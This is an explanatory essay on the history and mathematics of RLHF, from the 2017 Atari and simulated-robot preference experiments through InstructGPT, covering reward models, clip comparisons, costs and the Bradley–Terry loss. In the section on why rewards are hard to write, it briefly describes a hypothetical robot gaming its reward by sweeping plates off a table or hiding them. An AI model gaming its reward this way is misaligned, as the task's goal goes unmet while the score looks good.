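# From deep reinforcement learning from human preferences on Atari to RLHF for language models

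## Background: reward functions, agents and language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good performance. People compare pairs of samples of the model's behavior and mark which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the original model to score well on the reward model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to modern neural networks in 2017, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. By early 2022 OpenAI had used a later version of the method to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. ChatGPT came out later that year. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it used the InstructGPT methods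 with small changes in how it collected the data.

### An agent playing Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of blocks. The player earns points for each broken block and loses a life for each missed ball. Reinforcement learning treats the game as a loop. At each step, the program that plays, called the agent, receives an observation, which in the standard setup is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent then chooses an action, one of the joystick positions, and the game returns a new observation and a reward, which for Atari is normally the points just gained. The loop runs about fifteen times per second of play. An episode runs from the start of a game to the last lost life, and the record of its observations and actions is called a trajectory.

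The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters so that it collects more reward. A new network has random parameters, so at first the paddle jitters.

The aim is to maximize total reward over time, which is harder than grabbing the next point. Moving the paddle under the ball earns nothing at that moment; the points arrive a little later, when the ball reaches the wall. The algorithm has to work out which of the many earlier actions deserves the credit. Most setups also discount, so that a reward counts for less the further off it is. With rewards *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the agent maximizes the expected value of

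*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set γ to 0.99 for Atari. At fifteen steps a second, a point seven seconds away is then worth a little over a third of a point now.

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are policy-gradient methods, and TRPO and PPO also limit how much the policy can change in a single update. Value-based methods such as the deep Q-network (DQN) instead estimate how much future reward each action would bring, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

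Deep reinforcement learning agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, according to Christiano and colleagues, and every step in those hours needs a reward. An Atari game supplies these rewards automatically, but a person watching the screen could not score every step.

### Why the reward is hard to write

Few useful tasks come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear what that function should be. If the designer gives a point for each object that disappears from the camera's view of the tabletop, the robot can earn the maximum reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. If the designer adds a penalty for broken plates, the robot might do well by hiding them under a cloth. A simple reward that roughly captures the goal often produces behavior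 that maximizes the reward without achieving the goal. Even the standard simulated robots, whose task is often little more than moving to the right, have rewards that people built from distances, positions, velocities, penalties for large motor forces and, for at least one robot, a bonus for staying upright.

Summaries pose the same problem. The usual automatic metric, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still get the central fact backwards. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, chose summarization partly because they doubted that its quality could be measured without human judgment, and they cite earlier criticism that ROUGE agrees poorly with human ratings. Researchers had nonetheless been running reinforcement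 learning on ROUGE for summaries and on BLEU, a similar metric, for translation. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) list many of these projects in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Researchers could therefore already apply reinforcement learning to text, but the reward was the weak point.

An alternative is to show the machine what to do. In imitation learning, a person performs the task and the policy learns to copy the recorded actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the recorded actions, then trains a policy on it. Both methods need somebody who can do the task. Few people could control a many-jointed robot with a nonhuman body well enough to demonstrate a task, and Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, mention piloting a simulated helicopter, where the demonstrator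 would first have to become an expert. Judging behavior takes less skill, since someone who could never fly the helicopter can still see that it crashed. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in their survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, make the same point about feedback in general, writing that the trainer needs to judge the behavior accurately but need not be able to produce it. Imitation also limits how well a policy can perform. According to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a policy that only imitates cannot do much better than the person it imitates.

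This argument is somewhat weaker for language. Most people who can recognize a good summary can also write a passable one, and the later language experiments did use human-written examples. But Stiennon and colleagues observe that training a model to reproduce human text does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. It also pushes the model to copy the bad examples in the data along with the good ones.

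Collecting human judgments also takes time. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human work, which is part of why they combined comparisons with demonstrations.

### Learning from human judgments before 2017

Researchers were training agents on human approval before 2017. Lambert's short history of the field opens with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone presented in 2009. A person watches the agent and presses one of two keys to approve or disapprove. The system learns to predict this feedback, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-run effects before pressing the key. They tried it on Tetris and on Mountain Car, a small task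 where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used comparisons instead of approval. Their program ran two policies from the same starting state for a short stretch, ten steps in most tasks, and asked an expert which run was closer to the desired behavior. It then inferred the expert's policy from the answers. In the same year, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a system for learning from preferences whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues say they follow.

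These methods worked on small problems. The models in TAMER were linear functions of features, which are numbers a designer had picked as relevant (in Tetris, something like the height of the tallest column). Mountain Car has a state of just two numbers. The policies of Wilson and colleagues also relied on features, and their "expert" was a program that compared each run with a policy they had designed by hand, so the experiments didn't show whether real people could make the comparisons. Their queries also assumed a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. According to Christiano and colleagues, Akrour's group worked with small discrete problems or with four degrees of freedom, and assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features. That group also asked people to compare whole trajectories, so they had to watch two complete runs for each answer. Wilson's queries had already avoided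 this by using short stretches, and the 2017 system would also use short video clips, of one to two seconds.

A network that learns from raw pixels has no ready-made features and needs far more experience than a Tetris agent with a handful of weights. TAMER's tasks were easier because an agent could learn a good policy quickly, and a human trainer could watch much of the learning.

### Writing text as a series of actions

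A language model is a network that predicts text. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary; GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has 50,257 of them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions, each conditional on everything before it:

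P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network to assign high probability to the tokens that actually occur in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The model then generates text by sampling a token from its predicted distribution, appending it to the text, and repeating. A temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. Values below 1 favor the likelier tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the likeliest.

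A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from being useful. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continuing the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then produces text about Jeb Bush, an executive order on social services, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. This is a reasonable guess at what some web page might contain, but a poor answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

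The terms from Breakout carry over to this process almost one for one. The observation is the prompt, the text that a user supplies, plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which makes for about 50,000 options where the joystick has at most 18. The language model is itself the policy, since a policy is exactly a set of probabilities over the possible next actions. An episode is one response, and it finishes when the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Stiennon and colleagues set up their training in these terms, with one token per time step and a single reward for the finished summary. (One can also count the entire response as one action. Lambert describes RLHF that way, and the choice has consequences for the algorithm.)

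Generating text differs from playing Atari in two ways. Text contains no score, so the reward has to come from somewhere else, and the policy can already write before reinforcement learning begins. Random exploration would be hopeless because even a 24-token continuation, the length Ziegler and colleagues used for their style tasks, has roughly 10¹¹³ possible versions.

### The five experiments

Five experiments connect the Atari games to InstructGPT. OpenAI and DeepMind ran the 2017 and 2018 experiments jointly, and OpenAI ran the others alone. Several people co-wrote more than one of the five papers, and Paul Christiano co-wrote four.

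The starting policies in the table below range from a random network to a language model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further to imitate responses written by people. The 2018 algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), is a version of DQN that also learns from recordings of an expert player.

The label counts use different units. In 2017, 2018 and 2020, a label is one comparison between two items. In 2019, the labeler picked the best of four texts. In 2022, the labeler ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, though the pairs are far from independent. The 2018 figure is a maximum per game. People did the labeling in only some of the 2018 runs, and most of the labels came from a synthetic oracle, a program that answers comparisons by looking up the true game score.

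| Year and experiment | Task | Starting policy | Algorithm | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games; eight simulated robot tasks | Random network | A2C (Atari), TRPO (robots) | 5,500 per game; 700 per robot task |
| 2018, Ibarz and colleagues | Nine Atari games | Network pretrained to imitate an expert player | DQfD | Up to 6,800 per game, mostly from a synthetic oracle; 3,400 or 6,800 in the runs with human labelers |
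| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues | Continuing stories in a given style; summarizing news articles and Reddit posts | Pretrained GPT-2 with 774 million parameters | PPO | 5,000 for each style in the main runs; up to 60,000 for each summarization dataset |
| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues | Summarizing Reddit posts | GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters after SFT on human-written summaries | PPO | 64,832 comparisons |
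| 2022, Ouyang and colleagues | Following written instructions of many kinds | GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters after SFT | PPO | About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations; about 33,000 prompts with ranked responses |

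## How the 2017 system learned from comparisons of video clips

The 2017 system was an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, except that Christiano and colleagues replaced the reward from the game or physics simulator with the output of a reward model. The agent never received the game score, which the researchers used to measure how well each agent had done and, in some runs, to answer the comparisons automatically.

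### Three processes running at once

Playing, labeling and fitting the reward model all went on at the same time, and none of them waited for the others.

On Atari, sixteen copies of the game ran in parallel, and the algorithm updated the policy every five steps to increase its expected reward. The reward model calculated that reward, taking the same input as the policy and returning a single number. For the robots, the reward model took the current observation and the motor commands as input.

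The system cut clips of one to two seconds from the resulting trajectories and showed them to a person in pairs, side by side on a web page. The two clips almost never started from the same situation, so the labeler might have to weigh a good move in an easy position against a poor one in a hard position. Contractors had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and to pick the clip in which "better things happen." They used the arrow keys to answer left, right, tie or can't tell. The system stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and threw away the pairs that the labeler couldn't judge. To get more information from each label, it drew ten candidates for every pair it showed and kept the one on which three separately trained copies of the reward model disagreed most.

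The fitting process used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, to adjust the reward model so that the clip the person preferred got the higher total reward. In the general description of the method, this process fits all the comparisons gathered so far, but on Atari it cycled through only the latest 3,000. The limit was meant to keep enough weight on new labels, which reflected the agent's current behavior, as the total grew. The playing process then immediately used the updated reward model to set the reward for its next steps.

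Before the policy began to learn an Atari game, the researchers collected 500 comparisons of clips from a random policy and trained the reward model on them for 200 passes. This reduced the risk that the policy would irreversibly learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model. For the robots, these initial comparisons made up a quarter of the total. The labeling rate then fell during training. On Atari, it was half the initial rate after five million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The researchers wanted a decent reward model early, but they also needed labels for situations that an agent reaches only once it has improved. With real people the schedule was approximate, since the contractors worked at uneven rates.

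### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Because the reward model kept learning, the same screen could earn a different reward an hour later. This causes trouble for algorithms such as DQN, which stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. If the buffer also stores the old rewards, the agent learns from a mixture of outdated reward models. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could work with a changing reward, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on problems of this kind. They used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. Both are on-policy, meaning that they learn only from experience that the current policy has just produced, so every reward in an update is recent.

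The researchers kept the usual settings for both algorithms, except that they adjusted the entropy bonus for TRPO. This bonus, common in policy-gradient methods, is a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. They did this because TRPO mostly relies on its limit on the size of each update to keep the policy exploring, which they found may not be enough when the reward changes during training.

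On-policy methods need a lot of experience because they use each batch once and discard it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argued that this also wastes human effort. Their system reuses stored experience, recomputing all of its rewards whenever the reward model changes. With it, the simulated Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 queries, where the 2017 system had used 900. Their agent also explored before anyone gave feedback, which made the first clips that people judged more varied, but in a test on a four-legged walking robot, recomputing the rewards alone brought a large improvement. Ibarz and colleagues had done something similar in 2018 with their value-based agent, calculating rewards from the current reward model each time they drew a batch from memory. In hindsight, policy gradients were a cautious choice for the 2017 system, since the method did not require them.

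### Removing other clues to the task

For the agent to learn a task from comparisons alone, nothing else in the setup could reveal the task, but the standard environments reveal quite a lot. In the usual version of the Hopper task, for example, the episode ends when the robot falls over. If an untrained reward model happens to return a small positive number at every step, the agent can collect more reward by making the episode last longer, so it will learn to stay upright without any human labels.

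Christiano and colleagues removed these endings from the robot tasks and replaced them with a penalty for leaving the allowed range of positions, which the agent had to learn about through the comparisons. On Atari, the game still restarted after the last life, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or finished a game, so it experienced one continuous stream of play. The researchers also blacked out the score on all seven games, because a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it off the screen. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a driving game.

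The standard reward for the robot tasks included penalties for large motor forces. A person watching a video can't see how hard a motor is pushing, so comparisons couldn't convey these penalties, and the researchers removed them. The "true reward" in their robot results is therefore slightly simpler than the one other researchers used on the same tasks.

The researchers also normalized the reward model's output, mainly for stability. The comparisons show only which clip deserves the higher total reward. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the labels don't determine the reward's zero point. Its scale is also arbitrary for ranking clips. Deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to both, so the researchers shifted the rewards to an average of zero and fixed their standard deviation at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. This let them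 keep the A2C settings that worked for ordinary game scores.

This step is easy to get wrong. In 2018 Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system as a side project, which he described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. Training runs kept failing even though the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices looked fine. It took him a couple of months to trace the failures to faulty normalization of the rewards and the pixel data.

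### Results on eight simulated robot tasks

The robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them, a simulated body (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah or Ant) had to move to the right. In the others, an arm had to reach a target point, or a cart had to keep one pendulum or two linked pendulums upright.

With 700 labels from people, the agents performed nearly as well on average as the same algorithm trained on the true reward, though training was less steady and varied more from run to run. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic oracle's to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked for an upright robot. One of the researchers labeled two of the eight tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short, so only the other six provide evidence that outsiders can teach such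 tasks.

The researchers also ran the oracle with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels. At 1,400, the agents did slightly better than agents that received the true reward directly, which is odd because the oracle's labels were based only on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward may be better shaped, since it tends to reward any behavior that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent gets rewarded sooner. In the conference version, they added that the difference might instead come from changes in the relative scale of the rewards or from the entropy bonus. They did not settle the question, and the result is weak evidence that a learned reward is better than the true one.

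### Results on seven Atari games

Atari was harder, and results varied by game. The table shows how the agents did with synthetic labels. The comparisons with ordinary training come from Christiano and colleagues, and the scores come from a table that Ibarz and colleagues published a year later, which leaves out Space Invaders. Ibarz and colleagues don't state who gave the labels, but the score of 0 on Enduro suggests it was the oracle.

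| Game | Score, 3,300 labels | Score, 5,500 labels | Compared with training on the game's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | – | – | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
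| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Hard to learn either way |

A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so an average lead of 20 is nearly perfect play. A score of 20 in Breakout is more modest, since the expert game tester whose recordings Ibarz and colleagues used averaged 38, and DQfD reached 310 when it trained on the true score.

With 5,500 human labels, the system performed about as well as it did with the same number of oracle labels, or slightly worse, on most games. Its performance was often similar to what it achieved with 40% fewer oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this may be because labelers make mistakes, different contractors on the same run apply different standards, or contractors who work in bursts produce labels concentrated in a narrow part of the game.

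Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their color, the agent with human labels never got past the first level. The researchers thought that short clips might be too confusing to judge. In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that starts with random moves hardly ever does, so it has little to learn from. But people tended to prefer any clip that showed progress toward passing a car, and the agent with human labels scored well above the same type of agent trained on the true score, and about level with DQN.

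In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) described the same results more bluntly. They called the Enduro result superhuman and wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, "like Qbert and Breakout." In the paper, however, the Breakout agent improves a good deal but stays far behind ordinary training. Both descriptions are compatible with a score of about 20.

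Each human-feedback result, on Atari and on the robots, comes from a single run, while the other curves average three runs on Atari and five on the robots. A single run can mislead because deep reinforcement learning can give very different results from the same settings. When Rahtz reran a configuration that had worked on a toy problem, moving a dot to the center of a square, it succeeded in only one of three attempts. The broad finding that agents can learn many different tasks from human comparisons is still reasonably well supported, since it recurs across most of fifteen tasks. Claims about any one game are much less certain. The Qbert failure could be partly bad luck, and so could some of the gap between people and the oracle.

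### Behaviors that no score described

Games with a known score are useful for testing the method, but they don't require it. Christiano and colleagues therefore also trained three behaviors for which the environments offered no reward, and did the labeling themselves.

The best-known example is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It learned to flip, land upright and repeat the trick from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time. Over the same period, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a term for height, motor effort and backward sliding. It worked, but they judged the resulting flip a lot less elegant. This comparison covers only one trick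 and was made by people promoting the method, but it does show that a person can judge a backflip much more easily than describe it in code.

For the second behavior, a Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, learned to move forward on one leg. This took 800 queries and again less than an hour.

For the third, the researchers changed the goal of Enduro from passing other cars to staying level with them. The instructions told labelers that passing and being passed were both bad. After about 1,300 queries and four million frames, the agent kept almost exactly even with other cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background scenery confused it. The Atari screen and controls were the same as before, so changing the comparisons was enough to produce the new behavior.

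None of these behaviors has a score, so the evidence for them is videos and the researchers' own judgment that the agent did what they wanted.

### What the feedback cost

A contractor took three to five seconds on the average query, so a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which is about 930 hours of play at fifteen steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips, at 25 steps per clip, cover 275,000 of those steps, or a little over half a percent. Christiano and colleagues put the share at under 1%. (DeepMind's announcement gives about 0.1%, which looks too low for the Atari runs.)

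The researchers estimated that a training run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labor. They rented a machine with 16 processors and one graphics chip for about $700 a month, and a run took about a day. They counted 5,000 labels as five hours of work at the US minimum wage. The labor estimate is a little optimistic. Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750 labels per hour, which would raise it to about $48.

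Either way, the person and the computer cost about the same, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would soon make little difference. Even free labels would lower the cost of a run only from about $61 to $25. Paying someone the same wage to watch all 930 hours in real time would cost about $6,700 for one run of one game. Some earlier systems came close to requiring this, because their agents learned only during episodes in which a trainer was giving feedback.

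Most of the reduction in human work comes from the reward model. After learning from a few thousand comparisons, it can score millions of steps with very little computation, so human work no longer grows with the amount of play. Short clips also helped. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, which had earlier asked people to judge whole trajectories, and used less than ten times the human time.

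The $61 covers one successful run with the settings already known. Rahtz expected the reproduction to take three months, but it took eight and used about $850 of computing, much of it for debugging and for repeating runs to check whether successes were real. OpenAI made reproduction somewhat easier for others by releasing a version of the reward model and the labeling page. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the code is fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents.

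The number of labels used for games has continued to fall. *OPRIDE* (2026) describes a method that learns from recorded play, for which each human evaluator made only 50 comparisons per Atari game. With language models, the cost of human judgments rose. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

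## The part that stayed the same: turning comparisons into a reward

Between the Atari agents and InstructGPT, researchers replaced the task, the network, the algorithm and the starting policy, but kept the statistical method for turning a person's choices into a number. All five experiments used some form of the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

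### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength, which is a positive number. A judge who compares items 1 and 2 prefers item 1 with probability

P(1 over 2) = *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

If item 1 has a strength of 3 and item 2 a strength of 1, item 1 wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the usual approach, which Lambert derives step by step, is to write each strength as an exponential, *p* = exp(*r*), and have the network output the score *r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*r*₁) then gives

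P(1 over 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 0.5 for a gap of 0, 0.73 for a gap of 1, and 0.95 for a gap of 3.

The gap between two scores is also the logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring output is preferred, which makes scores fairly easy to interpret. When Stiennon and colleagues used their reward model to check the Reddit summaries they had filtered out of the training data, those summaries scored on average more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept. A gap of 0.5 means odds of roughly 1.6 to 1 against the filtered summaries, since exp(0.5) is about 1.6.

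Christiano and colleagues compare the method to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The Elo formula divides the rating difference by 400 and uses powers of ten, so a gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

### A worked example

Suppose that the reward model gives one summary a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first summary is σ(1.5) = 0.82. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

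- If the person picks the first summary, the loss is −log(0.82) = 0.20.
- If the person picks the second, the loss is −log(0.18) = 1.70.

Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. A comparison pushes harder on the gap when the person's choice is more surprising. The push equals the probability the model had given to the answer the person rejected, so it is 0.18 if the person agrees with the model and 0.82 if not.

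The 2017 system stored a tie as half a vote for each clip, so the loss for a tie is the average of the two losses, 0.95 in this example. That average is lowest when the two scores are equal, so ties pull scores together. Ties were fairly common on Atari games where points are rare, because two short clips often contained no points and the synthetic oracle then labeled them equal.

The plain formula handles careless mistakes badly. If the gap is 10, the model gives the favored choice a probability of 99.995%, and a labeler who picks the other one by mistake adds a loss of 10, as much as fifty ordinary agreements in the example above. But people make such mistakes at some steady rate, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.05 = 0.79, and the two losses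 become 0.24 and 1.54. Every choice now has a probability of at least 5%, so a single label can add a loss of at most 3.0. The losses published for the three language experiments have no such allowance.

### Five versions of the formula

| Experiment | What the labeler judged | Probability in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Christiano and colleagues | Two clips, usually from different situations | exp(Σ*r*₁) / (exp(Σ*r*₁) + exp(Σ*r*₂)), where Σ*r* is the sum of the rewards at every step of a clip |
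| 2018, Ibarz and colleagues | Two clips of 25 steps each | The same |
| 2019, Ziegler and colleagues | The best of four responses to one prompt | exp(*r*_best) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂) + exp(*r*₃) + exp(*r*₄)) |
| 2020, Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries of one post | σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂) |
| 2022, Ouyang and colleagues | A ranking of *K* = 4 to 9 responses to one prompt | σ(*r*_better − *r*_worse) for each of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs |

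In the games, the policy needed a reward at every step but the labeler judged a whole clip, so the method summed the per-step rewards to score each clip. If one 25-step clip averages 0.08 per step and the other averages 0.02, the totals are 2.0 and 0.5, and the probability that the labeler prefers the first is again 0.82. One label doesn't show which of the 25 steps made the clip better, so the network has to learn that from many clips that share similar moments. The sum also gives every step equal weight, which assumes that the labeler doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

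Christiano and colleagues also trained the robot agents on comparisons of single frames, and found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results as with clips. People took a while to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length.

Choosing among four continuations, as labelers did in 2019, spread the cost of reading each passage over more options. The formula is a softmax, the standard way to turn several scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With scores of 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the first continuation has a 60% chance of winning. With only two options, the softmax is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. (The loss as Ziegler and colleagues printed it lacks a minus sign. This must be a typo, since minimizing the printed version would train the model to predict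 the opposite of what people chose.)

Choosing the best of four responses leaves the order of the other three unknown. In 2022, labelers ranked all the responses instead, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit, learning the quirks of the responses it had seen and doing worse on new ones. Reward models of this kind tend to overfit if they go through the data more than once, and with shuffled pairs, a single pass already trained the model on the same response up to eight separate times. Many pairs were also redundant, because ranking A above B and B above C implies that A ranks above C.

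The researchers solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element, so the network scores each response once and all the pairs contribute to the same update. This needed much less computation, and the reward model became much better at predicting comparisons it hadn't trained on. Because the loss averages over the pairs, a ranking of nine responses counts no more than a ranking of four.

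Treating a ranking as a set of separate pairs is still an approximation. The exact extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. The 2019 loss models the first of these choices. According to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), Zhu and colleagues proposed Plackett–Luce for RLHF in 2023.

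### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, but in the games this left only one unknown number. If the reward model added a bonus to every step in one part of a game, its predictions would change for any comparison between a clip from that part and a clip from elsewhere. The labels therefore put all the situations on one scale, though this meant labelers had to make some awkward comparisons.

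In the language experiments, the labeler compared responses to the same prompt. These comparisons are much easier to judge, but they never connect one prompt to another. Suppose two responses to a cooking question score 2.0 and 0.5, and two responses to a legal question score 7.0 and 5.5. The reward model predicts the same preference for both pairs, because the scores in each pair differ by 1.5. The higher scores do not mean that the legal answers are better, since the model could add 5 to the score of every legal answer without changing its prediction for any pair.

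*Poolwise* (2026) gives a short proof of this. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, then adding any function *c*(*x*) of the prompt leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking within each prompt unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison even if the prompt accounts for none of the variation in one model's scores and nearly all of it in the other's. So a developer who pools responses to thousands of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring responses may be choosing them mostly by their prompts.

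Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards reflects how predictable people's choices are, not how much the choice matters. If two summaries differ only in one glaring typo and 95% of people pick the clean one, the gap should be about 2.9. If one summary omits an important fact, the other invents one, and people split evenly, the gap should be zero. When the labels come from an oracle that never makes a mistake, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so the labels don't determine how large the gaps should be.

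### What normalization fixes

All five experiments normalized the scores, for somewhat different reasons. In the games, the main reason was stability. The 2017 system also averaged three reward models, and it normalized each model's scores first because each model had its own zero and scale. Ibarz and colleagues renormalized every 100,000 agent steps, using the clips that people or the oracle had labeled so far.

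Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original language model. They wanted the scale to stay the same throughout their main summarization runs, in which they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a fresh final layer. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores, without rescaling them, so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labelers' demonstrations.

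In the language experiments, each of these procedures applies the same adjustment to all prompts, so it doesn't remove the unknown constant for each prompt. This could have caused a problem in 2019, when the researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. That reward was one standard deviation below the mean, so on average it was a penalty. But if the reward model scored every continuation of some passage below −1, a continuation that broke the rule would have received a higher reward than one that followed it.

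For the most part, though, the constants shouldn't change which policy is best. The policy doesn't choose its prompts, and it gets the same bonus for a prompt whatever it writes. The constants can still disturb training. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward, and then raises the probability of responses that beat the prediction. Until the value function has learned that legal questions score 5 points higher, a mediocre legal answer can score well above the prediction, and PPO will make it more likely. In the 2020 and 2022 papers, the value function started as a copy of the reward model, which probably gave it a head start.

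*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes PPO's updates, and offers a variant that avoids this by learning from the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt and standardizes the rewards within the group. It therefore doesn't need a reward scale common to all prompts, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) explains.

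### Why not ask for a score?

Scores have some advantages over comparisons. A rating from 1 to 10 could convey up to 3.3 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two options. It would also put all the prompts on one scale. *Poolwise* points out that a reward model trained to match ratings directly learns the overall level of the ratings for each prompt, because the loss grows when the model's average score for a prompt moves away from the raters' average.

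Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, though they didn't report measuring this. They did test whether comparisons are harder to learn from, by training a reward model to predict each clip's true total reward, supplied by an oracle, instead of the outcome of a comparison. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better. They thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them was hard. On Atari, the two methods performed very differently, but neither was consistently better. They had clipped the rewards there, so the model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative, which avoided the difficulty.

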